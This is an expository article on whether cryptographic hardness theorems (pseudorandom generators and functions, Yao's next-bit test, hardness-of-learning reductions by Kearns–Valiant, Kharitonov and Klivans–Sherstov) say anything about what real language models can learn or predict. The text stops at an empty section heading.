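# Do Cryptographic Hardness Results Apply to Real Language Models?

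## What do "indistinguishable" and "hard to learn" mean?

Cryptographic hardness results are theorems about what computers cannot do in a reasonable time. Most are conditional, meaning that if one problem is infeasible, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, then another task is too. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have used such theorems to argue that no attacker can tell the output of a good cipher from random noise. Learning theorists have used them to prove that no efficient algorithm can learn certain rules from examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples and then generate text, so both kinds of theorem seem to apply to them. How far the theorems apply depends on their assumptions and is hard to judge without exact definitions.

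### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define the model as a function. It takes a prefix $s$ and a candidate token $y$ and returns $q(y \mid s)$, the probability that $y$ comes next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole document $x$ of $n$ tokens:

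$$\bar q(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

A next-token predictor and a distribution over whole documents are therefore equivalent if we ignore how much computation each requires.

Training adjusts the model to lower its next-token loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for text from a true source $\bar p$ the loss depends only on the probabilities of whole documents:

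$$L(q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar p}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar q(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a model that gave the right token a probability of 1/8 every time would have a loss of 3 bits per token. Even a perfect model has some loss on text that is partly unpredictable, and this minimum is the entropy of the source. The loss above this minimum, summed over the document's $n$ tokens, is the KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\bar p}\log(\bar p(x)/\bar q(x))$, which is the average extra code length per sample from using the model's distribution in place of the true one. The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss by some amount lowers the KL divergence by $n$ times that amount. Engineers see only the loss, however, and because nobody knows the exact entropy of English, nobody can tell from a loss curve how much of the remaining loss is due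 to the language and how much to the model.

### Telling two sources apart

KL divergence compares complete distributions, and in practice people and programs only ever have samples. A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes a sample and guesses which of two sources it came from, answering "yes" (1) or "no" (0). Its advantage is how much more often it answers "yes" on one source than on the other:

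$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \bigl|\Pr_{x \sim X}[D(x)=1] - \Pr_{y \sim Y}[D(y)=1]\bigr|$$

Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads with probability 0.6. Given one toss, a distinguisher that answers "yes" on heads does so 60% of the time with the biased coin and 50% with the fair one, so its advantage is 0.1. No other rule does better. The statistical distance between two sources is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which here is also 0.1. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Haitner, 2011) states the general result that statistical distance equals the largest advantage any algorithm can achieve, however slow.

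With 1,000 tosses, the fair coin averages 500 heads and the biased coin 600, each with a standard deviation of about 16. A distinguisher that answers "yes" above 550 heads is wrong less than once in a thousand trials on either coin, so its advantage is above 0.998. (With 100 tosses and a cutoff of 55, it would be about 0.69.) As a rule of thumb, detecting a bias of $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ tosses. Similarly, if a language model's probabilities are slightly off at each token, a distinguisher may be able to detect the difference reliably from a large sample of output, even though it can learn almost nothing from one token.

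Cryptographers deal with this by requiring the advantage to be too small to detect with any practical number of samples. They measure size by a security parameter $n$, typically the length of a key, which a designer can increase at will. An algorithm is feasible if its running time stays below some fixed power of $n$. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $n$ grows, so $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $n^{-10}$ is not. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable when no feasible distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage.

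Unlike the coins, such sources stay indistinguishable when the distinguisher sees many samples. Goldreich (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness*, proves this for any polynomial number of samples, provided that an efficient program can generate both sources. The proof uses the hybrid argument, which is common in the subject. Suppose some distinguisher separates $m$ samples of $X$ from $m$ samples of $Y$ with advantage $\varepsilon$. For each $k$ from 0 to $m$, consider a mixed sequence whose first $k$ samples come from $X$ and the rest from $Y$. Moving $k$ from 0 to $m$ changes the distinguisher's rate of "yes" by $\varepsilon$ in total, so some single step must change it by at least $\varepsilon/m$. That step changes only one sample, so we can put an unknown sample in that position, generate the others ourselves, and distinguish $X$ from $Y$ on a single sample with advantage at least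 $\varepsilon/m$. If $\varepsilon$ is more than negligible, so is $\varepsilon/m$, which contradicts the assumption that $X$ and $Y$ are indistinguishable on a single sample.

Statistical closeness, meaning a negligible statistical distance, is a far stronger condition because it holds even against distinguishers with unlimited computing time. Computationally indistinguishable sources can differ about as much as two sources can. Goldreich gives a proof that some source of $n$-bit strings produces only $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ possible strings, yet no circuit of $2^{n/8}$ gates can tell it from uniform randomness with an advantage of even $2^{-n/8}$. For 256-bit strings, that is $2^{128}$ out of $2^{256}$, so the source never produces the vast majority of them. The proof picks the list of outputs at random. Any given small circuit will almost surely answer "yes" about as often on the list as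 on all strings, and there are few enough small circuits that some list works against all of them. Checking whether a string is on the list would distinguish the source from uniform randomness, but no feasible program can do this check.

In Goldreich's view, randomness is relative to the observer's computing power. He illustrates this with a coin toss. Someone asked to call the coin while it is in the air can only guess, even though its motion already determines the result. With good enough cameras and a fast enough computer, the same person might call it correctly.

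### Generators and the next bit

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output. Inverting means finding any input that gives that output, even if it isn't the original one. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product.

A pseudorandom generator, or PRG, is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible distinguisher can tell from random. A PRG that adds only one bit to an $n$-bit seed can be used to build one that adds many, by outputting the extra bit, using the remaining $n$ bits as a new seed, and repeating. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that PRGs exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions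 are quick to check are not quick to solve.

A pseudorandom generator's output can be statistically far from uniform randomness even though no feasible test can tell the two apart. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) gives the KL divergence of the output from uniform as the output length minus the seed length. A 128-bit seed stretched to a million bits therefore gives a divergence of 999,872 bits.

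An efficiently generated source passes all feasible tests exactly when its next bit is unpredictable, meaning that no feasible algorithm, given the bits so far, can guess the next one with probability noticeably greater than one half. This theorem is usually credited to Andrew Yao's 1982 work. It means that a generator only needs to be checked against tests that try to predict the next bit.

A predictor that beats chance gives a test, which runs the predictor and returns "yes" if the prediction was right. The converse uses another hybrid argument, which Reyzin sets out step by step in *Pseudorandom Generators*. Suppose a test $T$ returns "yes" more often on the generator's $\ell$-bit outputs than on random strings, by a margin $\varepsilon$. Consider strings whose first $i$ bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random. As $i$ goes from 0 to $\ell$, the rate of "yes" rises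 by $\varepsilon$, so for some $j$, going from $j$ to $j+1$ generator bits raises it by at least $\varepsilon/\ell$. To predict bit $j+1$ from the first $j$ bits, the predictor appends a random guess, fills the rest of the string with random bits and runs $T$. It keeps the guess if $T$ returns "yes" and flips it otherwise. The correct bit makes a "yes" more likely than the wrong bit does, so the prediction is right with probability at least $1/2 + \varepsilon/\ell$.

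Although the factor $\ell$ doesn't matter in the asymptotic theory, it considerably weakens the guarantee at any practical string length. For example, a test with advantage 0.1 on million-bit strings guarantees only a predictor that beats chance by one part in ten million.

Sources differ on how much of the theorem is in Yao's paper. Reyzin says the theorem is not in the printed version, and understands that Yao found a proof later but never published it. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) report in *How to Construct Random Functions* that the paper does state the part about generators, with a proof that contains all the ideas needed for the rest.

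Cryptographers ask whether any feasible test can tell a string from random, and machine learning engineers ask how well a feasible model can predict the next symbol. Yao's equivalence shows that these are the same question for strings of bits. A language model trained on the output of a secure PRG will stay at a loss of one bit per bit, the same as random guessing, even though the true entropy of the whole million-bit string is only 128 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) stresses that this holds for every polynomial-time observer who lacks the seed, whatever algorithm or class of functions the observer uses, so changing the neural architecture would not help.

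Yao's theorem uses coin tosses as its standard of comparison, but human text is nothing like coin tosses. Cao and Vempala extend the idea to any training distribution. In their version, a test that distinguishes a model's text from the training text yields a way to lower the model's loss.

### Learning a rule from examples

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali open their paper with a challenge from Alan Turing. Turing had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that returned a number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The paper formalizes this challenge by defining a pseudorandom function (PRF), an efficient keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone who can query it but lacks the key. An attacker may request the function's value at inputs of their choice, then name a fresh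 input and receive two strings, the true value and a random one. No efficient attacker should be able to tell which is which with a success rate noticeably above one half.

Any PRG that doubles the length of its seed can be used to build a PRF. The key is the first seed. For each bit of the input, the PRF runs the PRG on the current seed and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. That half becomes the seed for the next bit, and the half kept after the last bit is the output. Each $n$-bit input thus picks out one path down a binary tree with $2^n$ leaves. The tree is far too big to write down, but reaching any single leaf takes only $n$ steps.

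Turing's challenge is a learning problem, and learning theory's standard for success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random inputs $x$, each labelled with $f(x)$, where $f$ is an unknown rule from a known class of functions. It must output a rule $h$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. The learner must finish in time polynomial in the input size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. A class is PAC-hard if, given some hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this.

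A class that contains a family of PRFs is PAC-hard, and Goldreich notes that it stays hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may choose its own queries. The learner can get enough data but lacks the computing time to use it. Suppose $f$ is one of $2^{128}$ functions, one for each 128-bit key. A function that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs agrees with 9,400 random examples with probability below $0.99^{9400}$. Multiplying by $2^{128}$ candidates still leaves less than a 1% chance that any such function agrees with all the examples. So 9,400 examples are almost always enough for a learner with time to try every key to find a function that matches $f$ on at least 99% of inputs.

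Learning parity with noise (LPN) is a much simpler-looking problem that many researchers believe is hard. The task is to recover a secret string of bits from examples, each of which gives a random set of positions and the sum modulo 2 of the secret's bits there, with some of the sums flipped. If the secret is 1011 and an example picks the first, second and fourth positions, the correct sum is 1 + 0 + 1, which is 0 modulo 2. Without errors, Gaussian elimination quickly recovers the secret, usually from only a few more examples than there are bits. But elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If each answer is flipped with probability 0.1, a sum of 20 equations is wrong 49.4% of the time, which makes it nearly useless.

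Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that the best known algorithms for LPN take time exponential in the product of the noise rate and the secret's length, or somewhat less with an extremely large number of examples. They also note that recovering the secret is equivalent to distinguishing the noisy answers from random bits, so LPN is both a learning problem and a distinguishing problem.

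LPN is an average-case problem, because its secret, its examples and its errors are all random. Average-case hardness means that feasible algorithms fail on typical instances. Worst-case hardness means only that every feasible algorithm fails on some instance, possibly an unusual one. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of places, is hard in the worst case unless P equals NP. Yet by 2004 researchers had used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer to prove that one tour of 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest possible (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*).

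Cryptographers draw keys at random, so they need problems that are hard on average, and they would like to derive that hardness from hardness in the worst case. They can do this for learning with errors, a relative of LPN with a larger modulus, but the known derivations for LPN are weaker. Aggarwal and colleagues reach the noise levels that public-key encryption requires, but only by assuming that two decoding problems are hard at the same time, an assumption nobody seems to have studied before.

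PAC-hardness is also partly a worst-case notion. A PAC learner must succeed on every function in the class and under every distribution of inputs, so a class can be PAC-hard even if most of its functions that come up in practice are easy to learn.

### Hardness in the limit and at a fixed size

Asymptotic hardness describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem size goes to infinity, but it does not give a figure for any particular size. Concrete security is the number of operations the best known attack needs at a fixed size, expressed in bits, so 128 bits means about $2^{128}$ operations. It falls when someone finds a better attack.

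An asymptotic guarantee does not ensure security at any particular size. The negligible function $2^{-n}$ is larger than the non-negligible $n^{-10}$ at every size from $n = 2$ to $n = 58$, and knowing that an advantage is negligible does not bound it at $n = 40$. Likewise, an attack that is efficient asymptotically may be impractical. In Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. Goldreich remarks that the whole theory could be developed for inputs of fixed length but would be more cumbersome, so the usual theorems are asymptotic.

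Cryptographic hardness results also rest on beliefs that can turn out false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of studies rely on that assumption, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. That December, the two companies jointly disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, were unaffected, and P versus NP remained open.

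Even when all their assumptions hold, the theorems concern families of problems whose size grows without limit. A deployed language model is a single object with a fixed number of weights, trained on one corpus, so it is unclear what, if anything, the theorems rule out for it.

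## How does a cryptographic assumption make a learning problem hard?

Proofs that a class of functions is hard to learn usually work by contradiction. They show that an efficient learner could be used to build an efficient program that breaks a cryptographic system. If no efficient program can break the system, the learner cannot exist. The shortest proof of this kind uses pseudorandom functions (PRFs).

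### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

The first output bit of a pseudorandom function with secret key $k$ defines a rule $f_k$ that labels every $n$-bit input 0 or 1. Suppose an efficient learner receives $m$ random inputs labeled by $f_k$, for a random key $k$ it does not know, and returns a hypothesis $h$ that labels new random inputs correctly 51% of the time.

A distinguisher can use this learner to test an unknown function $g$, which is either $f_k$ for a random key or a truly random function, meaning an independent coin toss for every input. The distinguisher can query $g$ but cannot look inside it. It proceeds as follows:

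1. It picks $m$ random inputs, queries $g$ on each, and passes the inputs and answers to the learner.
2. It collects the hypothesis $h$ from the learner.
3. It picks a new random input $x$ and answers "yes" if $h(x) = g(x)$.

If $g$ is the PRF, the answer is "yes" 51% of the time. If $g$ is truly random, its value at $x$ is a coin toss unrelated to the training data, so $h$ is right half the time. The only exception is when $x$ happens to be one of the training inputs, which has probability at most $m/2^n$. The distinguisher's advantage is therefore at least

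$$0.51 - \left(\frac12 + \frac{m}{2^{n+1}}\right) = 0.01 - \frac{m}{2^{n+1}}.$$

With 128-bit inputs and a trillion examples, the last term is about $10^{-27}$, so the advantage is almost exactly 0.01. By definition, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage that large against a secure PRF, so no efficient learner can reach 51% accuracy. The same argument rules out weak learning, which means beating 50% accuracy by at least one over a polynomial.

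### Why the form of the hypothesis does not matter

The distinguisher runs $h$ but never inspects it, so $h$ can be a neural network, a decision tree or any other program. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, call this representation-independent hardness. The one condition is that $h$ runs in polynomial time. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that learning would otherwise be trivial, because the learner could leave all the computation to the hypothesis. For a PRF, the hypothesis could store the training examples and search through every key each time it labels an input.

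Many older hardness results do depend on the form the answer must take, which makes them much easier to avoid. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of rules that are an OR of three ANDs, such as "(a and b) or (c and not d) or (b and e)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard. But any such rule is equivalent to an AND of clauses, each an OR of three conditions, and the problem becomes easy if the learner may answer in that form. The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes each one that a positive example violates. With 100 variables, there are at most eight million clauses to check.

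Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular network of three threshold neurons can fit a given set of examples. Their theorem leaves open whether a larger network, or another kind of predictor, could learn the same rule easily. The PRF argument, by contrast, applies whatever kind of predictor the learner uses.

### Representing a function and finding it

A neural network can compute a PRF if it has the right weights. A PRF is an efficient program, so for each input length some circuit of moderate size computes it, and a network can copy that circuit gate by gate. For example, a neuron that adds $m$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and fires when the total exceeds $m-1$ computes the AND of its inputs. Someone who knows the key can build it into the weights and write down the network without training.

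Training has to find such weights from examples, and the reduction rules this out for any efficient method, including those not yet invented. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, is efficient in this sense when the number of steps and the size of the network are polynomial. Making the network larger does not help as long as its size remains polynomial.

A few thousand examples almost determine a function with a 128-bit key, so the learner does not lack information. Kearns and Valiant make this point by comparing public-key encryption with the one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with a long table of random bits. Nobody can learn a short rule for the table because none exists. With public-key encryption, a small circuit decrypts every message, which makes the learning problem "fair" in their sense, but only the owner of the private key knows the circuit.

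A transformer may be able to compute a function that is hard to learn, so a proof that transformers can express a computation does not show whether training will find it.

### Kearns and Valiant look for simpler functions

The PRF argument shows that Boolean circuits in general are hard to learn. Researchers in the 1980s mostly studied much weaker classes, such as logical formulas and finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time). Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions.

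In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore act as a learner and make her own training set by choosing messages, encrypting them and labelling each ciphertext with its message. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read other people's messages too.

The RSA cryptosystem is one of their examples. Its public key is an exponent $e$ and a number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes. Encryption turns a message $x$ into $x^e \bmod N$, and decryption raises the result to a secret exponent $d$, again modulo $N$. With the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, the message 4 becomes 31, because $4^3 = 64$ leaves remainder 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power modulo 33 gives back 4.

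The learner's task is to predict the last binary digit of the message from the ciphertext. The message 4 is even, so its ciphertext, 31, gets the label 0. Werner Alexi, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Claus Schnorr proved that anyone who can predict this digit noticeably better than chance can recover the whole message, so a learner with 51% accuracy would break RSA.

To make the function simpler, Kearns and Valiant did part of the decryption in advance. They added to each example the ciphertext's repeated squares modulo $N$, which for 31 are 4 and 16. Since $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, decryption now only requires multiplying 31, 4 and 16, and the product, 1984, leaves remainder 4. The eavesdropper could compute these squares herself, so including them reveals nothing new. The remaining work is a single long multiplication, which very shallow circuits can do.

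Kearns and Valiant concluded that Boolean formulas, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn even to an accuracy slightly better than guessing. They describe the threshold circuits as simplified neural networks. Besides the proof based on RSA, they gave versions based on the hardness of factoring and of a related problem about square numbers in modular arithmetic.

### Kharitonov fixes the distribution

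A PAC learner must work for every distribution of inputs, so Kearns and Valiant could choose a very odd one, made up of encrypted random messages and their squares. Kharitonov criticized such distributions as unnatural in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993) and proved a similar result for uniformly random inputs.

Kharitonov used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which repeatedly squares a secret number modulo a product of two primes and outputs the last bit of each result. In his learning problem, the input is a position in the output and the label is the bit at that position. The generator's security proof covers only a polynomially long run of consecutive bits, but random $n$-bit positions are spread over an exponentially long sequence. He therefore made the labeling rule repeat, so that all positions refer to one short stretch of output.

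The length of that stretch depends on how much data the learner uses. Suppose a learner reads at most a million labels and reaches 51% accuracy, and the stretch is 100 million bits long. The learner has then seen at most 1% of the bits. If the bits were truly random, it could only guess the rest, so its accuracy would be at most 50.5%. The extra half a percentage point therefore distinguishes the generator's output from random bits. By results that Kharitonov cites, anyone who can distinguish the two efficiently can also factor large numbers.

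Kharitonov extended the theorem to every distribution except those that repeat inputs so often that a learner can beat guessing by remembering labels. Formulas and shallow threshold circuits therefore do not become easy to learn merely because the inputs look ordinary. However, the function being learned still contains a cryptographic generator.

### Klivans and Sherstov reach one hidden layer

A single threshold neuron computes a halfspace, a function that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. Efficient algorithms can learn a single halfspace. An intersection of halfspaces outputs 1 only when all of them do, so a network can compute it with one hidden layer and an output neuron that takes the AND. In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2009), Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of $n^\varepsilon$ halfspaces on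 $n$ inputs are hard to learn for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. Networks with a single hidden layer are therefore also hard to learn.

They also changed the assumption. Their proof uses two cryptosystems by Oded Regev whose security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to find the shortest step from one grid point to another. Anyone who could break Regev's systems for random keys could solve every instance of such a problem, though for one of the two systems this would take a quantum computer. Factoring has no comparable guarantee that random instances are as hard as the worst ones.

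One of these systems decrypts by multiplying the ciphertext by a secret number and checking whether the result lies within 0.25 of a whole number. The possible results therefore fall into alternating "near" and "far" intervals. Excluding each "far" interval takes one quadratic inequality, and the AND of these inequalities performs the decryption. To turn the quadratic inequalities into halfspaces, Klivans and Sherstov add the product of every pair of inputs to each example, which turns 100 inputs into 5,050. The resulting inputs are far from independent, so this distribution is at least as artificial as the one Kharitonov criticized.

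Later results need fewer neurons. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) proves hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than $\log\log N$ in $N$ dimensions, assuming that even quantum computers need exponential time for the lattice problems. For two halfspaces, nobody has found an efficient algorithm for arbitrary distributions or good evidence that none exists. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely, 2021) proves hardness for networks closer to those that engineers use. These are shallow networks of ReLU neurons, a standard modern type, on inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The proof assumes that certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist, which is a less standard assumption than the lattice ones.

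### Typical keys but untypical functions

Cryptographic proofs show that learning fails for typical keys. A learner that reached 100% accuracy for one PRF key in a hundred and 50% for the rest would average 50.5% over random keys, which is enough to break the PRF. So if the PRF is secure, any efficient learner must fail on nearly every key.

The theorem does not show that a typical network in the class is hard to learn, let alone one that computes something people care about. There are at most $2^{128}$ functions with a 128-bit key, and a class of networks large enough to contain them also contains vastly more functions unrelated to cryptography.

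In Kharitonov's construction, even most of the specially built functions may be easy for a given learner. A learner with enough time can read the whole repeating stretch and memorize it. For each polynomial time limit, some small part of the class is too hard. A slower polynomial-time learner can handle that part, but no single polynomial-time learner can handle every part.

### What NP-hardness gives without cryptography

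PAC-hardness requires only one hard function for each learner, so a proof that nearly every key gives a hard function shows more than it needs to. Learning theorists have long hoped to prove PAC-hardness from a weaker assumption, such as P ≠ NP. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that if certain standard kinds of proof could do this, a large hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

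Blanc and colleagues avoid the barrier by limiting the number of examples. They build a learning problem from satisfiability (SAT), the NP-hard problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. Each function in their class is defined by one SAT formula and its solution. An error-correcting code turns the solution into a longer string, and an input that names the formula and a number $i$ gets the $i$-th bit of that string as its label. All other inputs get the label 0.

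A learner with unlimited time needs only a handful of examples, because one useful input reveals the formula and the learner can then solve it. With about as many examples as the formula has variables, learning is fast without solving the formula, because the labels reveal most of the encoded solution. A learner with few examples and little time cannot learn. If it could succeed from 20 examples, someone could solve a SAT formula by trying all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible sets of labels, running the learner on each and checking whether the decoded hypothesis satisfied the formula.

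If some NP problems have no efficient randomized algorithm, then no polynomial-time learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to $\log n$, although a number proportional to $n$ is enough. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

This learning problem is a poor substitute for a PRF for studying what a model can learn from a huge corpus. It stops being hard once the learner has enough examples, whereas a PRF stays hard to learn with any polynomial number of them.

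### What to check before applying such a theorem

To apply one of these theorems to a real model, a reader has to identify the function the model must learn and the distribution of its inputs. If a training corpus contained RSA ciphertexts followed by the decrypted messages, Kearns and Valiant's theorem would bear on how well a model could predict those messages from the ciphertexts, but it would not limit the model's predictions of the rest of the corpus. Zhao gives the same warning about Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, whose hard examples are encrypted random messages, not natural images or language. These theorems do not settle whether human language contains anything equally hard.

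Hardness also depends on what the learner receives. In these theorems, it gets inputs and final labels, and sometimes it can choose the inputs. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that choosing the inputs does not make Boolean formulas easy to learn. Seeing the intermediate steps can make a difference. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that transformers are not efficiently learnable in the worst case, but that researchers believe next-token prediction is easy in practice on step-by-step solutions that are rich and uniform enough.

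The size of the problem matters because the theorems are asymptotic. Kharitonov states his theorem for all "sufficiently large" $n$ without saying how large $n$ must be. Even when a reduction gives exact sizes, they can be far from those used in practice. In Kearns and Valiant's RSA construction, $\ell$-bit primes give examples of up to $4\ell^2 + 8\ell + 2$ bits. For 1,024-bit primes, a common size, a single training example could take 4.2 million bits, or about half a megabyte. A learner that needs $2^{130}$ operations does not contradict the security of a 128-bit key, because trying every key would take less computation.

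Finally, the assumption has to be true. If someone found an efficient way to factor large numbers, Kharitonov's proof would still be valid, but it would no longer show that anything is hard to learn. The functions might still be hard to learn under a different assumption. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem would be unaffected because it relies on the hardness of lattice problems, not factoring. Tiegel's stronger version requires the lattice problems to take exponential time, so a much faster algorithm could undermine it while still being too slow to undermine the original.

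## Which data can be generated easily but not predicted?

A program that writes a document can choose the contents in one order and print them in another. A language model has to produce the text in the printed order, which can be much harder.

### The factoring prompt

Cao and Vempala give the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A short program can write any number of correct sentences of this form by picking two random primes, say 89 and 97, multiplying them to get 8633, and printing "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97." This is fast even for primes with hundreds of digits, because the program can draw random numbers and test each one until it has two primes. A model that writes the same sentence from left to right has to print 8633 before either factor, and must then factor it using only that number to finish the sentence correctly.

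An appendix to their paper turns this into a proof. For each length $n$, the data are sentences of this form about the product of two random primes with $n/4$ digits each. Cao and Vempala assume that, for large enough $n$, no efficient algorithm can factor such products more than 1% of the time. Anyone could factor with an efficient language model by giving it the sentence up to the word "are" and letting it write the rest, so the model must get the factors wrong at least 99% of the time. They conclude that the statistical distance between the model's text and the data is at least 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

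The figure of 0.99 needs a stronger assumption, because a model that generates freely can write more often about numbers it can factor. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of factoring a tenth of the products and no chance with the others. It then succeeds on 1% of random products, as the assumption allows. But if it writes only about the products it has a chance of factoring, a tenth of its sentences are correct, and the distance can be as low as 0.9. In general, the overlap between its text and the data is at most the square root of its success rate on random products. Cryptographers usually assume that this success rate is negligible, and under that assumption the distance approaches 1.

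The difficulty comes entirely from putting the product before its factors. If the sentences had the form "89 × 97 = 8633", a model would only need to write two random primes and multiply them. A model that can write hidden notes could choose the primes in its notes, then print the product followed by its factors. It would generate perfect sentences, but it still could not complete a sentence that began with somebody else's product.

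### Sampleable and computable distributions

Fortnow calls a distribution sampleable if an efficient randomized program outputs each string with the right probability. A distribution is computable if an efficient program can calculate, for any string $x$, the total probability of all strings up to and including $x$ in alphabetical order.

Fortnow proves that a distribution over strings of bits is computable exactly when it has an efficient next-bit predictor. Strings with the same prefix are next to each other in alphabetical order, so subtracting one running total from another gives the probability of the prefix. The chance that the next bit is 1 is then the probability of the prefix followed by 1, divided by the probability of the prefix. Conversely, multiplying next-bit probabilities gives the probability of any prefix, and a running total is a sum of prefix probabilities. For the string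 101, the running total is the probability of starting with 0, plus the probabilities of 100 and 101. A string of $n$ bits needs at most $n+1$ terms, even though nearly $2^n$ strings may come before it.

Every computable distribution is sampleable, since a program can draw one bit at a time from the next-bit probabilities. The reverse is false if one-way functions exist. For example, a program can pick a random $x$ and print $f(x)$ followed by $x$, where $f$ is one-way. Anyone with an efficient next-bit predictor for this data could recover $x$ from $f(x)$ bit by bit, which would invert $f$. So no choice of weights can make a feasible next-token predictor match this distribution.

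For other data, a good predictor exists but training cannot find it. Fortnow's example uses a cipher such as AES, a widely used standard, with a fixed secret key. Each sample is an encrypted 128-bit block followed by the original block, also 128 bits. Someone with the key could build a predictor that treats the encrypted block as random and then works out the original with certainty, for a loss of 128 bits per sample. Without the key, both blocks look random, and the loss is about 256 bits. An efficient training method that always found the best predictor would break the cipher.

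### What a good model of pseudorandom data looks like

The output of a pseudorandom generator (PRG) is also sampleable but not computable. A model trained on it cannot learn the true probabilities. Fortnow proves that any feasible model that does at least as well as the uniform distribution must itself be almost uniform.

Let $D$ be the distribution of the generator's $n$-bit outputs, $U$ the uniform distribution and $\mu$ the model's distribution. The theorem assumes that circuits of polynomial size can compute $\mu$, and that $\mu$ gives every string a probability of at least $2^{-n^k}$ for some fixed $k$. Then

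$$\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\mu) \le \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,U) \quad\text{implies that}\quad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\mu)\ \text{is negligible.}$$

Fortnow argues that neural networks roughly meet both conditions. A trained network is a circuit with its weights built in, and the softmax formula that produces its probabilities never gives exactly zero.

The proof compares code lengths. Encoding a string $x$ takes $\log(1/\mu(x))$ bits with the model and $n$ bits with the uniform distribution. Let $f(x) = \log(1/\mu(x)) - n$ be the difference.

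1. On the generator's outputs, the average of $f$ is $\mathrm{KL}(D\|\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(D\|U)$, which by assumption is zero or less.
2. On truly random strings, the average of $f$ is $\mathrm{KL}(U\|\mu)$, which is never negative.
3. The two averages can differ only negligibly. Otherwise a distinguisher could compute the model's code length for a string, scale it to a number between 0 and 1, and answer "yes" with that probability.

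So $\mathrm{KL}(U\|\mu)$ lies between zero and a negligible amount. For example, suppose the model encodes every million-bit string in at most 20 million bits, and no feasible distinguisher has an advantage above $2^{-64}$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(U\|\mu)$ is at most 20 million times $2^{-64}$, or about $10^{-12}$ bits.

If the model gives some strings a probability of zero or nearly zero, the divergence can be large or infinite. Fortnow therefore mixes a tiny amount of the uniform distribution into the model, which barely changes its loss. The theorem then shows that the original model is statistically close to uniform.

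A feasible model therefore has a total log loss of about a million bits on a million-bit string generated from a 128-bit seed. An observer with unlimited time has a total loss of only 128 bits on average, because it can compare the start of the string with the outputs of all $2^{128}$ seeds until few still fit, and then predict the rest.

But nobody without the seed can notice the difference in the model's output. With the factoring sentences, by contrast, anyone can multiply two made-up factors and see that they are wrong.

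### Separating structure from noise

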